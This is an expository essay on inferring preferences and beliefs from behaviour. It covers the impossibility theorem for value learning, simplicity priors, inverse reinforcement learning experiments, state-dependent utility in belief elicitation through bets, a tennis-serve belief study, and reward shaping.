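Suppose the AI decides on each of ten days whether to hide the cake in Nora's office or leave it on her desk. It scores a point for each day it does what she would want, but it doesn't know whether she would always want the cake hidden or always want it on her desk. Its regret is the best possible score, 10, minus its actual score, so the largest possible regret is 10. If the AI hides the cake on $k$ days, its regret is $10 - k$ if she wants the cake hidden and $k$ if she wants it on her desk. These add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5. Hiding the cake on five days guarantees a regret of 5, and no plan can guarantee less.

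The general proof uses the same idea. Everitt and colleagues pair each reward function with its mirror image, which turns a high reward into a low one. A plan's total rewards under the two add up to a constant, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals. The bound comes from the reward function with the largest gap. The AI can't do better by watching first, because its observations are compatible with both members of the pair.

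This limits what a plan can guarantee. An AI that assumes Nora wants to be healthy may still be right, and then it will have no regret. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that her behaviour alone can't justify the AI's confidence in that assumption.

### Why simplicity might not help

Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. A planner that hates everything and always fails does surprisingly well by this standard, even though it sounds contrived.

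Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only a short added instruction, to apply $p$ to $R$, to output the policy. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

In the other direction, a few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair only needs a planner that ignores its input and a reward that is always zero. The greedy pair needs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, plus a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair also needs a minus sign in each half. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program, then

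$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra code. For example, suppose the shortest program for Nora's whole policy is a million bits long and each piece of extra code takes 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

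The lengths depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for Nora's sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if it never takes more than $c$ extra bits to convert a compatible pair into a degenerate pair or into its negation. A language is reasonable if $c$ is intuitively small.

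They argue that ordinary programming languages should qualify as reasonable because the conversions are so short. But "intuitively small" isn't a precise definition, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The sensible pair might well be the shortest in a language with built-in commands for wanting and believing, but its designer would have had to decide what wanting and believing are, and so would have built the answer into the language.

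Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for c-reasonable languages, the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair, and any sensible pair is within $c$ bits of its negation. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this.

The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if those digits were high. A full account of a person has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some change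 their minds when they hear an argument. So specifying the sensible pair seems to require information about whose judgement it reflects, which isn't in the policy. The third is that people have looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

None of these arguments is decisive. Human behaviour is complicated too, so a complicated pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. If Nora's brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a set of desires, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. A degenerate pair's program would then have to contain the sensible pair plus some extra code, so the sensible pair would be slightly simpler.

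The argument from extra information may also count against theories it shouldn't, such as those in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, which also determine what would have happened if things had been different. A list of the events lacks that information, but few physicists would conclude that the list is the simpler theory.

A defender can reply that physicists can test many claims about what would have happened by setting up the situation and watching. No such experiment can show whether eating the cake was a mistake, because Nora's policy already includes what she would do in every situation. But the sensible pair gives an exact figure for how far each of her choices falls short of the best one. If no short program can calculate these figures from her policy, the sensible pair has to be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a program or proved that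 none exists, so the conjecture is still open.

Even a small difference in length can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. If the sensible pair were the simplest by 20 bits, it would be far more probable under the prior than the degenerate pairs, even though all of them count as similarly complex in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

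The negated pair is harder to rule out, because which version is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest one. It would be strange if Nora's values depended on that.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could also penalise running time, since the greedy pair runs the whole policy once for every available action. That penalty wouldn't affect the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can also avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's code. The planner can then recognise that the code contains the policy and run the policy just once.

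Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Nora is indifferent in the supermarket and greedy everywhere else.

### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, are claims about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would make it possible to infer a person's values from data.

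*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds such assumptions into a model of simulated agents that can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. It uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's values, beliefs and biases together from its walking route to a place to eat.

In one case, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although a shorter one leads past a donut shop. It may be avoiding the donut shop because it knows the donuts would tempt it. Or it may have been heading for a noodle shop on the long route, without knowing that the shop was closed. The model can't separate this agent's beliefs from its tastes. If the agent is confident that the noodle shop is open, the route makes the most sense if it likes noodles a lot. If it knows that the shop is closed, the route fits any taste for noodles equally well.

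In another case, the agent chooses donuts twice and the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, since nearby donuts could have tempted it. An analyst who ignored temptation would infer that it prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the agents' routes. People who knew that the agents had accurate beliefs rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

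These inferences are possible despite the theorem because the family of agents is so narrow. Every agent in it is more likely to take an action the better it expects the result to be, so none can be trying to fail. That is a normative assumption, though it looks like an ordinary modelling choice. The family also allows only two kinds of systematic mistake, temptation and false beliefs, so the model would lead to wrong inferences about a person who made other kinds.

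Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of listing them in advance. They simulated twelve kinds of planner, some with false beliefs, such as an overconfident planner that underestimated the chance of slipping off its path. Each planner moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They then trained a neural network to infer how the planner worked and what its rewards were. To score the result, they had an optimal planner pursue the inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

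| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the planner is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume it is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn them together with no such starting point | 2.6% |
| Learn the planner first from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

The method learned almost nothing useful without either some known rewards or an assumption that the planner is roughly rational, as one would expect from the theorem. These results don't show that people are roughly rational, because Shah and colleagues built the simulated planners themselves.

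Learning the planner also lowered scores when the planner was optimal. The two learning methods that worked scored about 87%, while a method that used an exact model of the planner scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network as an approximate planner. But an exact model is safe only if it is the right one. The same model scored below 9% on some of the noisy planners.

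Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still learning what to do, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They find that if the learner's average regret eventually falls to zero, an observer can infer only which action is best, not how much better it is than the others.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues find the best action by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last in each situation and 0 to everything else. This is the reward function from the degenerate greedy pair. It is a good guess here because they assume that the learner ends up doing well, which makes the learner's final actions a fair guide to what is good for the learner. If we applied the same method to Nora, we would conclude that she should eat the cake.

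Under the stronger assumption that the learner's choices approach a softmax rule with a known temperature, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards, up to an added constant in the simplest setting. These results are about agents that learn, so they don't directly help with a fixed policy. They also don't solve the basic problem, because both assumptions are about the planner and aren't derived from the learner's behaviour.

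### Labelling the parts of a known algorithm

Two planners with the same policy can use very different algorithms, so an observer could try to inspect the algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player who has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare hands.

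Alice may call because she wants to win money and has estimated from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he probably has the four tens. The rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and so are the beliefs, but each combination of reward and belief leads her to call.

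Alice's algorithm could show what she wants. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The difference is easy to see when the variables have names such as "chance of winning". But a brain has no variable names, so an observer would have to work out which quantity is the chance of winning before inferring what she wants.

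Armstrong develops this point in a later post, *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy. *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the policy. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes correct labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from the policy, but not for inferring the labels from the algorithm.

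Suppose an algorithm has two modules that both receive observations and feed into a third, which chooses the action. An observer could call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, and the diagram would look the same. The observer could also draw the boundaries so that nearly everything belongs to the action selector and the other two modules only pass signals along, which is the indifferent planner again. Armstrong thinks that simplicity favours such labellings, because they don't require specifying where the real boundaries are.

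One reader objected that dividing an agent into parts usually makes it simpler to describe. For example, when hockey teams switch ends, saying that each team now wants to score in the other net is much easier than describing every player's new movements. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a description shortest probably isn't the one that best separates preferences from everything else, but he agreed that it might be and that researchers should test this experimentally.

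Another reader asked what would happen if no part of the algorithm corresponded to preferences and onlookers only calculated them from it. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. This view is close to the as-if reading of belief and desire, and it makes the choice of labels depend partly on the onlooker's purpose.

His solution is to add assumptions about what each label means. One is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so new observations should affect the "preferences" module less. Under this assumption, channel 55 in the maze network looks more like a belief, because its activations change as soon as someone moves the cheese. Turner's definition of motivation doesn't include this assumption, so he could still call the channel motivational.

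## A bet on recovery from illness

Economists who infer beliefs from bets must also assume something about preferences, usually that money is worth the same to the bettor whatever happens. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a case where that assumption is hard to accept. Guillain-Barré syndrome has left a man completely paralysed, and he may or may not recover within a year. An analyst wants to know how likely his wife thinks recovery is. She loves him, and extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered.

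Suppose she gives her husband a 10% chance of recovering, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered as if he didn't. The analyst offers her a ticket that pays a dollar if he recovers. At 25 cents, she gains 75 cents if he recovers and loses 25 cents if he doesn't. The possible gain is worth 0.1 × 3 × 0.75 = 0.225 to her, and the possible loss is worth 0.9 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.225. So 25 cents is the most she will pay, and an analyst who thinks money is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives him a 25% chance.

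In general, if her probability is $p$ and money is worth $k$ times as much on recovery, her highest price is

$$x = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of Tsakas's paper, uses a more extreme value of $k$. In that version, the wife will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. She seems to be 90% sure that he will recover, but she actually thinks he has only a 10% chance of recovery. She will pay so little because money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

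Paying her for accuracy doesn't help. Suppose she agrees with a leading specialist that he has a 10% chance of recovery. The analyst asks her for a probability and pays her a dollar minus the squared distance between her answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if he recovers and 0 if he doesn't. If money had a constant value for her, she would do best to answer 10%. But if it is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, she does best to answer 25%. Compared with answering 10%, she loses about 5 cents if he stays paralysed and gains about 25 cents if he recovers. An experimenter who knew the specialist's estimate might then wrongly accuse her of wishful thinking.

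The problem can arise from existing investments as well as from affection. Tsakas points out that investors often copy the forecasts of large institutions without knowing what those institutions already own. An institution that would lose heavily in a housing crash may bet on a crash as insurance, even if it thinks a crash is unlikely.

### What Savage's theorem guarantees

Decision theorists know the problem from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). Savage, a statistician, had proved the best-known theorem for deriving beliefs from choices. In his framework, a person ranks *acts*, each of which assigns a prize to every state of the world. If the rankings satisfy his axioms, there are a probability $p$ and a utility function $u$ such that the person ranks every act $f$ by its expected utility, $\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$. (The theorem requires infinitely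 many states, so this sum is a simplification.) The probability is unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its unit and zero point. But $u$ depends only on the prize, so each prize has the same utility in every state.

Two of the axioms seem to justify this. One requires that if you prefer one prize to another, you still prefer it when you would receive either one only if a certain event happened, unless you treat that event as irrelevant to every choice. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which event you would rather bet on.

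Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, tests these axioms on a version of Aumann's example. Mrs Smith faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants his opinion of her chances. If she lives, $x$ dollars will be worth $x$ to him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change that:

| If she died, he would be | Value of $x$ dollars to him then | His belief that she will live | What his bets suggest |
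|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 50% | No consistent belief |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 67% | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every $x$ | 50% | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 50% | She has a 67% chance |

The cautious husband violates the axiom about the size of the prize. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the second bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the first is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he prefers the second. For a prize of $9, the second is worth 0.9 and the first 1.5, so he prefers the first. The ascetic husband violates the other axiom, because he wants more money if she lives and less if she dies.

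The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, and so does the wife in Tsakas's example. An analyst couldn't tell from their choices that the probability from Savage's theorem isn't the one they hold. The axioms guarantee that some account with a constant value of money fits a person's choices, but that account may be false.

If the value of money may vary with the state, the probability is no longer unique, for the same reason that two edits could produce the same choices at the two doors. The wife's price of 25 cents also fits a belief of 50% if money is worth a third as much to her on recovery as it is otherwise. Baccelli (2021) infers in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an analyst could give everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms the same beliefs and explain all the differences in their bets by their utilities.

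Even a probability of zero is ambiguous. Someone who ignores every prize payable in a particular state may think the state impossible or, like the devastated husband, find the prizes worthless there. Choices reveal more about desires than about beliefs. If a state matters to someone's choices, those choices show how the person ranks prizes within it and how risk-averse they are there, but not how much a dollar in that state is worth compared with a dollar in another.

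Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the "unique" probability depends on which prize the analyst treats as constant in value. For example, suppose that a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen next year, and that a trader is equally willing to bet on either rate when the prize is a dollar. If dollars have a constant value, she gives each rate a probability of 50%.

If the prize is instead 300 yen, it will be worth $3 at the first exchange rate and $2 at the second, so she would rather bet on the first. If we assume that yen have the same value to her at both rates, her bets imply probabilities of 60% and 40%. Both analysts can apply Savage's theorem to the same trader, and each gets a single set of probabilities.

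The same is true of the wife. Her bets would reveal her probability of 10% if the analyst replaced each dollar with a token worth $1 on recovery and $3 otherwise, because she values that token equally in both cases. But the analyst would have to know how she values money in each case to design the token.

### Savage's reply

Savage agreed with Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also proposed describing the prizes more fully, so that Mr Smith's prize is "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just $50. Mr Smith can value these two prizes differently without violating any axiom, because the state is now part of the prize.

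Baccelli has two objections. First, Savage's framework requires a person to rank every possible assignment of prizes to states. One of these assignments gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails, and no one could offer him that. Second, the proposal leaves no way to say that the value of money depends on the state. Insurance economists routinely say this, for example when they assume that money is worth more or less to people who are ill.

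The first objection seems stronger, because it is hard to see how an impossible offer could reveal what anyone believes. A framework can do without a way to express state-dependent utility if it can describe the same situations in other terms.

### Betting on the treatment

Tsakas keeps the bets but changes what they are about. Suppose the husband enters a trial of a new drug, with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife knows this, but not which treatment he received. He doesn't know he is in a trial, so his hopes can't affect his health. If she learned he had received the placebo, her belief about his recovery would be the same as if there had been no trial. The analyst therefore needs to find her probability of recovery given the placebo.

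The analyst puts the probability that he had the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. She thinks the drug helps, so recovery makes the placebo seem less likely.

Bets can elicit honest answers to both questions. For the first, the analyst offers her a bet on the placebo that is void unless her husband recovers. Any money she wins or loses is then worth three times as much to her, so the factor of three cancels out. The second bet is void if he recovers, so money is again worth the same to her whether she wins or loses.

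Let $r$ be her overall probability that he recovers in the trial. Her two answers have to average out to the 50% chance of a placebo:

$$0.25\,r + 0.5625\,(1-r) = 0.5,$$

which gives $r = 0.2$. The rest follows by multiplication:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

She gives him a 5/50, or 10%, chance of recovering on the placebo. The table also shows that she thinks the drug would raise this to 30%, which the analyst didn't need to know in advance. Together, the 10% and the 25 cents she would pay for the original ticket imply that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

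Other facts, which Tsakas calls *proxies*, can replace the treatment. For example, the wife could hear that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that this doctor is as likely to be a charlatan as an expert. A charlatan's prediction wouldn't change her belief, so the analyst can ask her how likely the doctor is to be a charlatan if her husband recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. This version also works for questions whose answers are already settled but unknown to the person betting.

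### The assumption that replaces the old one

The method now assumes that, given her husband's health, the wife doesn't care which treatment he had. This replaces the assumption that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. Tsakas compares this change to the use of instrumental variables in econometrics. An econometrician who can't assume that a cause is unrelated to hidden influences looks for another variable that affects the outcome only through that cause. That the variable has no other effect on the outcome is also an assumption, but it can be easier to defend if the variable is chosen well.

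The new assumption could still be false. Tsakas notes that it requires the drug to have no side effects that matter to her. She might also care which treatment her husband received because, if he had the placebo and stayed paralysed, the drug would still be worth trying and she might need money to buy it.

Suppose this makes a dollar worth 20% more to her after a failed placebo than after a failed drug. Her bets would then imply a 61% chance that he had the placebo if he stays paralysed, instead of 56.25%, and the method would put her belief in recovery at about 15%. If she had instead valued money 20% more on recovery, the original ticket would have implied just under 12%. The new assumption is easier to believe, but a small violation of it can cause a larger error.

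The proxy also needs to be fairly informative. In principle, any correlation between treatment and recovery is enough, but when the correlation is weak, small rounding errors matter. If she thought the drug raised the chance of recovery only from 10% to 11%, her exact answers would be 47.6% and 50.3%. Rounding them to 48% and 50% would make the calculated belief zero. With the stronger drug, rounding the answers to 25% and 56% gives 9.7%, which is close enough for most purposes.

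The calculation also assumes that she follows the rules of probability when she reasons backwards from recovery to treatment. An early draft of *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* extends the method to people who update differently, but the analyst then needs more data to measure how they update.

### Do choices leave anything out?

Decision theorists who favour the as-if reading of beliefs would say there was nothing to correct. To them, a belief of 25% with a constant value of money and a belief of 10% with a tripled value are two descriptions of the same betting behaviour, and choosing the first is a convention, like choosing a unit of measurement.

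Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting bets. Suppose the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and wants to use the wife's belief as an estimate. In the insurance example, the conventional description puts her belief at 90%, so the employer extends the contract even though she actually thinks the chance is 10%. Mrs Smith has a similar reason to ask what her husband believes, since she might refuse the operation if he thought it would probably kill her.

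The employer needs a good forecast, and he can judge a forecaster with a long record by how often the forecasts come true, without settling what anyone really believes. A defender of the convention could make this argument, but it doesn't help much with a wife's forecast about her husband's illness, because he has the disease only once and she has no such record.

Tsakas also offers a compromise for people who reject talk of actual beliefs. They can treat the 10% as a parameter in a larger model that covers bets on the treatment as well as bets on recovery. The method then defines subjective probability, and they don't have to assume that the number was in the wife's mind all along.

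Baccelli thinks economics can't give up on identifying people's beliefs, because many of its results rely on assumptions about them, such as the assumption that several people start with the same prior. He grants, though, that many predictions need only the product of probability and utility in each state.

### Evidence beyond choices

Baccelli goes further and argues that choices alone can never completely solve the problem if a person has no influence over the event. People who can influence an event may reveal more. For example, an archer who would win $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, and some theorists use such efforts to separate beliefs from utilities. Mr Smith can't affect his wife's operation, so this approach doesn't apply to him.

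Baccelli's claim is hard to dispute in the case of the devastated and downhearted husbands, because every choice they could make fits several beliefs. He offers only a conjecture about people whose tastes vary more between states. He imagines someone who likes money in two states and dislikes it in two others, and whose attitude to risk differs between the two states in each pair. He knows of no way to recover that person's beliefs from ordinary choices.

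The solution he discusses most comes from Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, who ask people to rank hypothetical lotteries with stated probabilities. Suppose the wife imagines that her husband has a 50% chance of recovery, and says that a bonus of $1 if he recovers would be as good as a bonus of $3 if he doesn't. Her answer doesn't depend on how likely she really thinks his recovery is, so it suggests that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. Her real price of 25 cents then implies that she believes he has a 10% chance of recovery.

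According to Baccelli, rankings that keep the chance of recovery fixed aren't enough to identify her belief uniquely. She also has to compare lotteries with different chances of recovery, such as a certainty of "$100 and he has recovered" and a certainty of "no money and he is still paralysed". She may well have a clear preference between these, but no one can give her the choice. Even this method can't fully identify the devastated husband's beliefs, but it can show that he ignores the bets because the money wouldn't matter to him, not because he thinks his wife is certain to live.

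The proxy method is not a clear counterexample to Baccelli's claim, even though real bets can provide both of the wife's answers. Those bets also fit the account on which she gives recovery a 25% chance and values money equally whether or not recovery occurs. That account matches her answers only if she thinks the chance of a placebo is about 43% rather than 50%.

A direct bet on the treatment wouldn't rule this out. The wife who believes in the 50% chance would pay only 43 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he had the placebo, because the placebo makes recovery less likely and money is worth less to her if he doesn't recover. The other account predicts the same price.

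The analyst prefers the 10% because the husband's doctors told his wife that the chance was 50%, and the analyst assumes that she believed them. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from her choices. Tsakas accepts that his method still needs assumptions from outside the choice data, but he claims that an analyst who can choose the proxy can usually find one for which common sense supports those assumptions.

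## Tennis serves and other choices where the reward is known

The wife's bets were hard to interpret because nobody knew what money would be worth to her if her husband recovered. Professional tennis players are easier to interpret because we can be fairly sure they want to win. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses them as an example of people whose beliefs an analyst can infer by treating the reward as known.

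In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) estimated what six players who reached world number one believed about their own serves: Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic, Andy Murray, Pete Sampras and Andre Agassi. The data came from the Match Charting Project, whose contributors record whether each serve goes to the receiver's left, right or body, and what happens next. The main analysis covers ten pairings of server and receiver on hard courts, with about 1,000 to 2,400 serves each.

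One player serves throughout a tennis game, and the winner is the first to have at least four points and a lead of two. A server who misses the first serve of a point gets a second. In the most far-sighted version of the model, the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The value of serving in direction $d$ in situation $x$ is then the chance of winning the game from there:

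$$W(x,d)=p_{\text{in}}\left[p_{\text{win}}\,W(x^{+})+(1-p_{\text{win}})\,W(x^{-})\right]+(1-p_{\text{in}})\,W(x^{\text{miss}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the chance that the serve lands in, and $p_{\text{win}}$ is the chance that the server wins the rally if it does. Both can depend on the situation and the direction. $x^{+}$ is the situation after the server wins the point, and $x^{-}$ is the situation after the server loses it. A missed first serve leads to a second serve, and a missed second serve loses the point. The situation includes the score and the directions of the last two first serves, because repeating a serve may make it more accurate or easier to return.

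The server in the model picks the direction with the highest value, apart from small random influences. Real servers vary their directions a lot. A server who wants to win and is rarely swayed by chance would vary this much only if he thought the directions were about equally good, so under the estimated beliefs the directions are much closer in value than they were in the actual results.

Anderson and colleagues then calculated how well the players could have done with accurate beliefs. Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic. They estimated that he would have won 92% if he had always chosen the best direction and Djokovic hadn't adapted. They found significant gains for all ten pairings and concluded that the players' main problem was false beliefs about their serves rather than poor planning. Nadal could have achieved almost the entire gain by considering only the current point,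 if he had known the real odds.

### How much the known reward settles

The estimated beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the players plan. Anderson and colleagues fitted three versions of the model, in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. Each version gives a set of beliefs, and those beliefs imply how many games the server should expect to win:

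| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Implied by beliefs: plans for the serve | Plans for the point | Plans for the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 85% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

Nadal is far too pessimistic about his serve against Federer if he plans for the whole game, but roughly right about how often he wins if he plans for the point. Anderson and colleagues take the pessimistic estimates as evidence that most players don't plan for the whole game. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the players' beliefs are not too far from the truth. The estimation method relies on the same assumption, since it fits a single set of probabilities to both the players' choices and the results of their serves, so the results pull the estimated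 beliefs towards the real odds. In the study, planning for the point fitted best for four pairings, planning for the serve for three and planning for the game for one. For the other two, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three.

Knowing the reward isn't enough by itself to identify a player's beliefs, either. The model has 298 situations and three directions, so a complete record of his choices would contain 596 independent probabilities, while his beliefs consist of 1,788, one $p_{\text{in}}$ and one $p_{\text{win}}$ for each direction in each situation. Anderson and colleagues reduce the beliefs to 32 numbers by assuming, for instance, that the score itself doesn't affect the odds. On a second serve, a player's choice depends only on the product of $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{win}}$, so he would rate a serve that lands in 90% of the time and then wins 60% of rallies the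 same as one that lands in 80% of the time and then wins 67.5%.

The assumed reward might also be slightly wrong. A player wants to win the match as well as the game, and he may vary his serve to stop the receiver from learning where to stand. He could then know that one direction is currently better and still not use it every time. Anderson and colleagues accept that receivers would adapt to the best strategies they found, which are predictable, and advise players not to adopt them. They also tested more varied strategies that would be harder to detect, and these still did better than the players' own. This makes it less likely that the wish to be unpredictable fully explains the players' choices, but only a trial in real matches could show how quickly receivers would adapt.

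Finally, the analysis assumes that the ball goes where the server aimed. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), an experiment with college players, separates the aim from where the ball lands. It values an aim by averaging over the places where the ball might land. Without this distinction, an analyst could mistake a badly hit wide serve for a decision to serve at the body.

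### When neither the reward nor the beliefs are known

The tennis formula is a special case of the *Bellman equation*, which describes the value of an action when actions have later consequences. Let $r(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the agent's probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future. The total value of the action, its *Q-value*, is

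$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. For any given reward, beliefs and discount factor, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation.

Now replace the agent's beliefs with any others, $p'$, and define a new reward by

$$r'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_{s'}p'(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

If we put $r'$ and $p'$ into the Bellman equation, the two sums cancel and leave the original Q-values. Since the equation has only one solution, an agent with the new reward and beliefs has the original agent's Q-values, and so the same policy.

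Consider an invented angler, Tom, who can fish at a lake or a river. His discount factor is 0.5.

| Where he is and what he does | What happens | Reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake: fish | Stays at the lake | 2 | 5 |
| Lake: walk | Reaches the river | 0 | 6 |
| River: fish | Stays at the river | 6 | 12 |
| River: walk | Reaches the lake | 0 | 3 |

Tom walks to the river and fishes there. Walking from the lake has a Q-value of 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6, because being at the river is worth 12.

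Suppose Tom instead believes that the path from the lake loops back to the lake. His best option at the lake is worth 6, so the formula gives a reward of 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 for walking. He now enjoys the walk itself, but he behaves just like the original Tom. If he thinks the path reaches the river with probability $c$, the matching reward for the walk is $3-3c$. An analyst can explain the same behaviour by a stronger belief that the path reaches the river or by more pleasure in walking.

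A real angler would probably change his mind about the path when he found himself at the river, but an agent with a fixed policy could make the same discovery every day without changing its behaviour.

The reweighting rule for the two-door agents can't make an impossible state possible, but here $p'$ can be anything. Noisy choices distinguished agents A and B under softmax, but they don't distinguish the two versions of Tom. Both versions have exactly the same Q-values, so they make the same mistakes equally often. The Q-values match exactly because the reward can depend on everything the agent sees and does.

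Tom's policy consists of two numbers, his chances of walking at the lake and at the river. To explain it, an analyst has to specify nine numbers: four rewards, four probabilities of ending up at the river, and the discount factor.

If the analyst knows that walking is worth nothing to Tom and that the rest of the table is right, pleasure can't explain his choice. Tom would walk only if $c$ were above 0.5, so his choice shows that he thinks the path is more likely than not to reach the river. To find the exact value of $c$, the analyst would also need to know how often Tom makes mistakes and how those mistakes depend on Q-values. The tennis study relies on the same kinds of assumption.

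### Known beliefs and an unknown reward

Economists more often make the opposite assumption, which Manski questioned, that people's expectations are correct. They call this *rational expectations*. They then only have to infer the reward, but several rewards still fit people's choices.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the remaining ambiguity, known as *reward shaping*. Give each state any number $\Phi(s)$, and change the reward to

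$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

Every Q-value in state $s$ rises by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions in that state doesn't change. At each step the agent gains the $\Phi$ of its current state and loses the discounted $\Phi$ of the next one. These gains and losses cancel along any route, leaving only the $\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

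For Tom, let $\Phi$ be 0 at the lake and 4 at the river. Fishing at the lake is still worth 2, but walking to the river now has a reward of −2, fishing at the river is worth 8, and walking back is worth 4. This Tom dislikes the walk to the river and likes the fishing there more than the original Tom does. He acts exactly like the original Tom, although both know where the path goes.

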